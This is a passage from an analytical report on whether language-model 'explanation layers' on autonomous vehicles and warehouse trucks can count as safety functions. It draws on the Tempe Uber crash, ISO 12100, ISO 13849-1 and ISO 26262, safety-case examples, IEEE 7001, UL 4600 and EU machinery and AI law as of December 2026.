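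The evidence from San Francisco is less independent than the NTSB's. Cruise commissioned both the technical analysis and a review of its dealings with regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the law firm that reviewed those dealings had both Cruise and GM as clients, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. This lack of independence is a bigger problem for the findings about who knew what than for those about what the sensors recorded.

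### Recorders and explanations that cross components

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store timestamped records of the robot's sensor data, internal state and decisions. Investigators could then reconstruct how a robot moved and why it acted as it did.

In the Tempe crash, Volvo's factory-fitted modules stored only 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact. The NTSB used these data to check Uber's figures for the car's motion. This check was valuable because the two systems recorded separately. But only the records from Uber's software showed the classifications and the suppressed braking.

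A recorder of this kind on the warehouse truck would store the detected objects, the trajectories the planner considered, the state of the laser zone, and every brake command with the component that sent it. An explanation layer could turn those records into sentences. Engineers should keep the sentences too, because a supervisor may have acted on them, but the original records are still needed to check whether the sentences are accurate.

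Even complete records can be hard to interpret when a failure involves several components. Gilpin (2023), in *Accountability Layers*, distinguishes internal explanations, which give one component's reasons, from system-wide explanations, which connect those reasons into a mostly causal chain. In Tempe, the internal explanations might have been:

- *Classifier:* this is a newly identified bicycle.
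- *Path prediction:* a new object has no history, so this bicycle probably follows its lane.
- *Braking:* the software has just detected an emergency, so braking waits one second.

Each component followed its design, but together they failed to protect Herzberg. HEXAR, which has a separate explainer for each component, would normally select one component's explanation, and an engineer who read only that one could miss the others.

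Gilpin also wants components to use explanations to challenge one another before a failure. For example, a checker could flag a contradiction if the car treats a bicycle as new when its sensors have detected something in almost the same place for three seconds. If that flag can change the car's plan, the explanation is no longer parallel to control. Gilpin's paper outlines a research programme and doesn't report tests of the idea, but the Tempe data would be good for testing it.

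### Where the layer fits in ISO 12100

ISO 12100, the general standard for machine design, sets the same order for reducing risk as the ISO/IEC guide: safer design, then safeguards, then information for users.

An explanation layer can help designers with the first step. Suppose the warehouse's owner learns from the truck's log that half of its protective stops happen at one blind corner, and limits trucks there to 0.5 metres per second. A truck braking hard then stops in about 8 centimetres instead of 75. This reduces the risk, but the reduction comes from the speed limit and would be just as large if a worker had suggested the limit.

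The laser scanner belongs to the second step. A parallel layer can't belong to that step unless it can control the robot, and it would then have to meet the requirements for a safety function. A layer that only helps a person press the emergency stop sooner improves a backup. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, states that emergency stops may not substitute for other safeguards.

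Live commentary fits best in the third step, but it must still meet the requirements of the Machinery Regulation. Information needed to control a machine must be unambiguous and must not overload the operator. Operators must also be able to check at any time that a warning device works. A warning lamp can have a test button for this, but a test message from a language model shows only that the screen works, not that the next explanation will be right.

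The regulation's maintenance section fits the explanation layer better. It requires automated machinery to have a connection for diagnostic fault-finding equipment, and a log that helps engineers locate faults serves the same purpose.

### What a safety function has to achieve

A safety function needs a precise specification of what triggers it, what it must do, how fast, and what happens when part of it fails. For the truck's laser stop, this could be "when anything enters the zone, cut power to the motors and apply the brakes within 0.3 seconds". The truck must also stop if the scanner loses power.

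Designers then have to show that the function is reliable enough. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, has five performance levels, from *a* to *e*. Level *d*, a usual requirement for detecting people near driverless trucks, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

An explanation layer that a supervisor relied on to prevent collisions would be very far from meeting the limit for level *d*. If it wrote 60 messages an hour and was as accurate as the best version of HEXAR, which included a false statement in 7% of its explanations, about four messages an hour would contain a false statement. Even if only one in 10,000 of those were dangerous, the rate of dangerous messages would be about 420 times the limit.

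The comparison is rough, because the limit mainly concerns random hardware failures. For software mistakes, standards rely more on how engineers specify, develop and test the program. Meeting those requirements isn't much easier for a language model, because nobody can specify in advance the correct sentence for every scene.

Experience alone is also a slow way to demonstrate such reliability. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures happen less than once per million hours, a developer needs about three million hours of operation without one. A fleet of 100 trucks running day and night would take almost three and a half years.

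### Showing that the layer cannot disturb the safeguards

A layer that isn't a safety function can avoid these requirements only if its developers show that it can't disturb the components that perform safety functions. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls this freedom from interference. Developers have to consider how one program could delay another, corrupt its memory or send it bad data. If they can't rule out these problems, the less critical program must usually meet the same standard as the critical one.

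Suppose a manufacturer saves money by running the truck's stop logic and its explanation layer on one computer. A stop command normally takes 0.15 seconds to reach the brakes. Zhang and Ma found that a language model could make other robot software take up to 2.5 times as long, which would raise the delay to 0.375 seconds. The truck would travel 0.56 metres before braking and 0.75 metres while braking, a total of 1.31 metres. The laser zone is 1.2 metres long, so the truck would hit the person even though the explanation layer never sent a command to the brakes.

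The simplest way to keep the explanation layer from interfering with the stop logic is to run them on separate computers connected by a one-way data link. If they share a computer, engineers can reserve processor time and memory for the stop logic. Either way, engineers should measure the robot's stopping time when the layer is running normally, when it is overloaded, when it crashes and when it sends malformed messages.

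Uber's test car turned off Volvo's proven collision avoidance whenever Uber's experimental software was driving, which made the car less safe. According to the NTSB, both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. After the crash, Uber made it possible to keep Volvo's warning and automatic braking on, so the conflict could have been solved earlier.

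### Two fragments of a safety case

A safety case connects claims to evidence, so whether explanations count depends on the claim. The following fragment, with invented figures, uses the truck's explanation log to support a claim about fault diagnosis:

- *Claim:* after a protective stop, the log names the correct cause at least 90% of the time.
- *Conditions of use:* maintenance staff read the log while the truck is stationary. Nobody uses it to decide whether a truck is safe to restart.
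- *Evidence about accuracy:* engineers staged 300 stops with known causes, including people, loose pallet wrap, a dirty scanner and lost laser data. The log named the correct cause in 291.
- *Evidence about missing data:* when engineers deleted the cause from the truck's records, the log reported "cause unknown" instead of inventing one.
- *Evidence about interference:* the truck's stopping time was the same with the layer running, overloaded and switched off.

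This is a reasonable argument. A result of 291 out of 300 is consistent with a true accuracy of about 94% or more for the kinds of stop the engineers staged. ROS Help Desk's poor results on hidden causes suggest that unexpected faults could be harder, so staff should keep comparing the log with what they find during repairs. When the log is wrong, a mechanic may replace the wrong part, but the laser scanner still protects people in the aisle.

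In the next fragment, the manufacturer uses the same layer to support a claim about collisions:

- *Claim:* the truck will not strike a person in the aisle at a harmful speed.
- *Evidence:* over six months, the layer reported "Stopped for a person" 10,000 times. Reviewers watched video of a sample of these stops and saw a person in 98% of them.

The evidence could be accurate and still not support the claim, because it covers only the times when the truck stopped. If the truck had failed to stop for another 50 people, the log would contain the same 10,000 messages. The reviewers also checked only that a person was present, so they would not notice if pallet wrap had caused a stop.

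To repair this argument, the manufacturer needs to know how often the truck meets people and how often it fails to stop, which more convincing explanations would not show. Ceiling cameras could count every encounter independently of the truck's sensors. Engineers could also send dummies into the aisle, some half hidden behind racks, and test the truck fully loaded and on a slippery floor. If the truck passed 3,000 representative trials without a failure, they could be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 such encounters. They would still need the failure rates of the scanner and brakes, because 3,000 trials are too few to reveal rare hardware faults.

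The log can help with part of this once engineers have shown that it records causes correctly. They could use it to count how often the planner slowed the truck in time and how often the scanner had to stop it. An increase in scanner stops would be an early sign that the person detector was getting worse. If the safety case also relies on a supervisor who reads the explanations, engineers also need to measure how often supervisors intervene in time, including when they don't expect a fault.

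### IEEE 7001 and UL 4600

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard published in 2022, defines transparency as honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form the recipient can understand. It sets testable levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for several groups, including users, bystanders, safety certifiers and accident investigators.

For users, level 3 requires the system to briefly explain its latest action when asked. Level 4 adds answers about what it would do in a given situation, and level 5 requires continuous explanations adapted to the user. A parallel layer could provide all of these, but one that only captioned the camera image would not meet the definition. The levels don't measure how often a robot hurts people, and a high level for users doesn't imply a high level for investigators, who need records more than conversation.

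UL 4600, another voluntary standard, first published in 2020, concerns the safety of autonomous products. It requires a safety case covering the product's whole life, but it doesn't prescribe a technology or a minimum number of test miles. Developers must also define measurements that would reveal when a claim in the safety case stops being true. The truck's count of scanner stops could be one such measurement.

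Motional, the robotaxi developer whose car carried CW-Net, applies UL 4600 among other standards. Its main claim in its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) is that its system is free of unreasonable risk. It supports this with three claims about how the company manages safety, how well the vehicle copes with failures and how well the vehicle drives. The evidence it cites for driving skill comes from simulation, closed tracks and public roads.

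Motional also reports more than 2 million autonomous miles without an at-fault incident. This is limited evidence, since it is consistent with a true rate of about one at-fault incident every 670,000 miles. But unlike an explanation of the cars' decisions, it is evidence about what the cars did.

### European law in December 2026

The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation are the EU laws that matter most for the warehouse truck. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended both in July 2026 and postponed several of their requirements.

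| Requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI Act: tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: mark AI-generated text so that software can recognise it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Machinery Regulation: general safety requirements | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act: records, transparency and human oversight for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
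| The same for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Corresponding requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, which the Commission still has to write | By 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, the Machinery Directive of 2006 still governs new warehouse trucks. The AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems don't yet apply to anyone. When they do, these systems will have to record events automatically, come with information that lets users interpret their output, and allow a person to intervene or stop them. That person must also be made aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system, the problem the NTSB found in Tempe.

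These requirements will apply to the truck through the Machinery Regulation. The amendment removed machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk rules, and the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. That regulation excludes most motor vehicles, and the AI Act leaves the detailed requirements for self-driving cars to vehicle legislation.

The duties already in force are about informing people. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026) confirms that the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system was not postponed. If the truck's explanation layer answers questions in conversation, its provider probably has to comply, unless it is obvious that the answers come from a machine. The provider may also have to mark the text as AI-generated. A false message, such as "Aisle clear" when a person is standing in the aisle, could still meet both requirements.

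The Machinery Regulation comes closer to requiring an explanation layer. From January 2027, its ergonomics rules will require some machines with self-evolving behaviour to communicate what they are about to do and why, where relevant, in a way operators can understand. However well a manufacturer explains the machine's behaviour, it must also meet separate rules that require the machine to stay within its task and permitted space, and require data about its safety-related decisions to be available for a year.

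The regulation also covers remote supervision of autonomous mobile machines such as the truck, where relevant. The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's movement and surroundings, with alerts about present or impending danger, and must be able to stop the machine. A paragraph of fluent text would not be enough on its own, but it could accompany a map and live video.

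### When an explanation layer becomes a safety component

How strictly EU law treats an explanation layer depends partly on what its provider intends it to do. Under the amended AI Act, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. AI used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance or convenience is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people.

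The definition would probably not cover a log that mechanics read while the truck is stationary. It might cover the same software if supervisors used its display to decide whether to stop a moving truck, because a false "Aisle clear" could persuade someone not to press the stop button.

If a manufacturer advertises an explanation layer as a way to prevent collisions, the layer is much more likely to count as a safety component, because the advertisement states a safety purpose. The manufacturer may then need an outside assessment. According to a summary by the European Parliament, the Machinery Regulation requires one for safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour.
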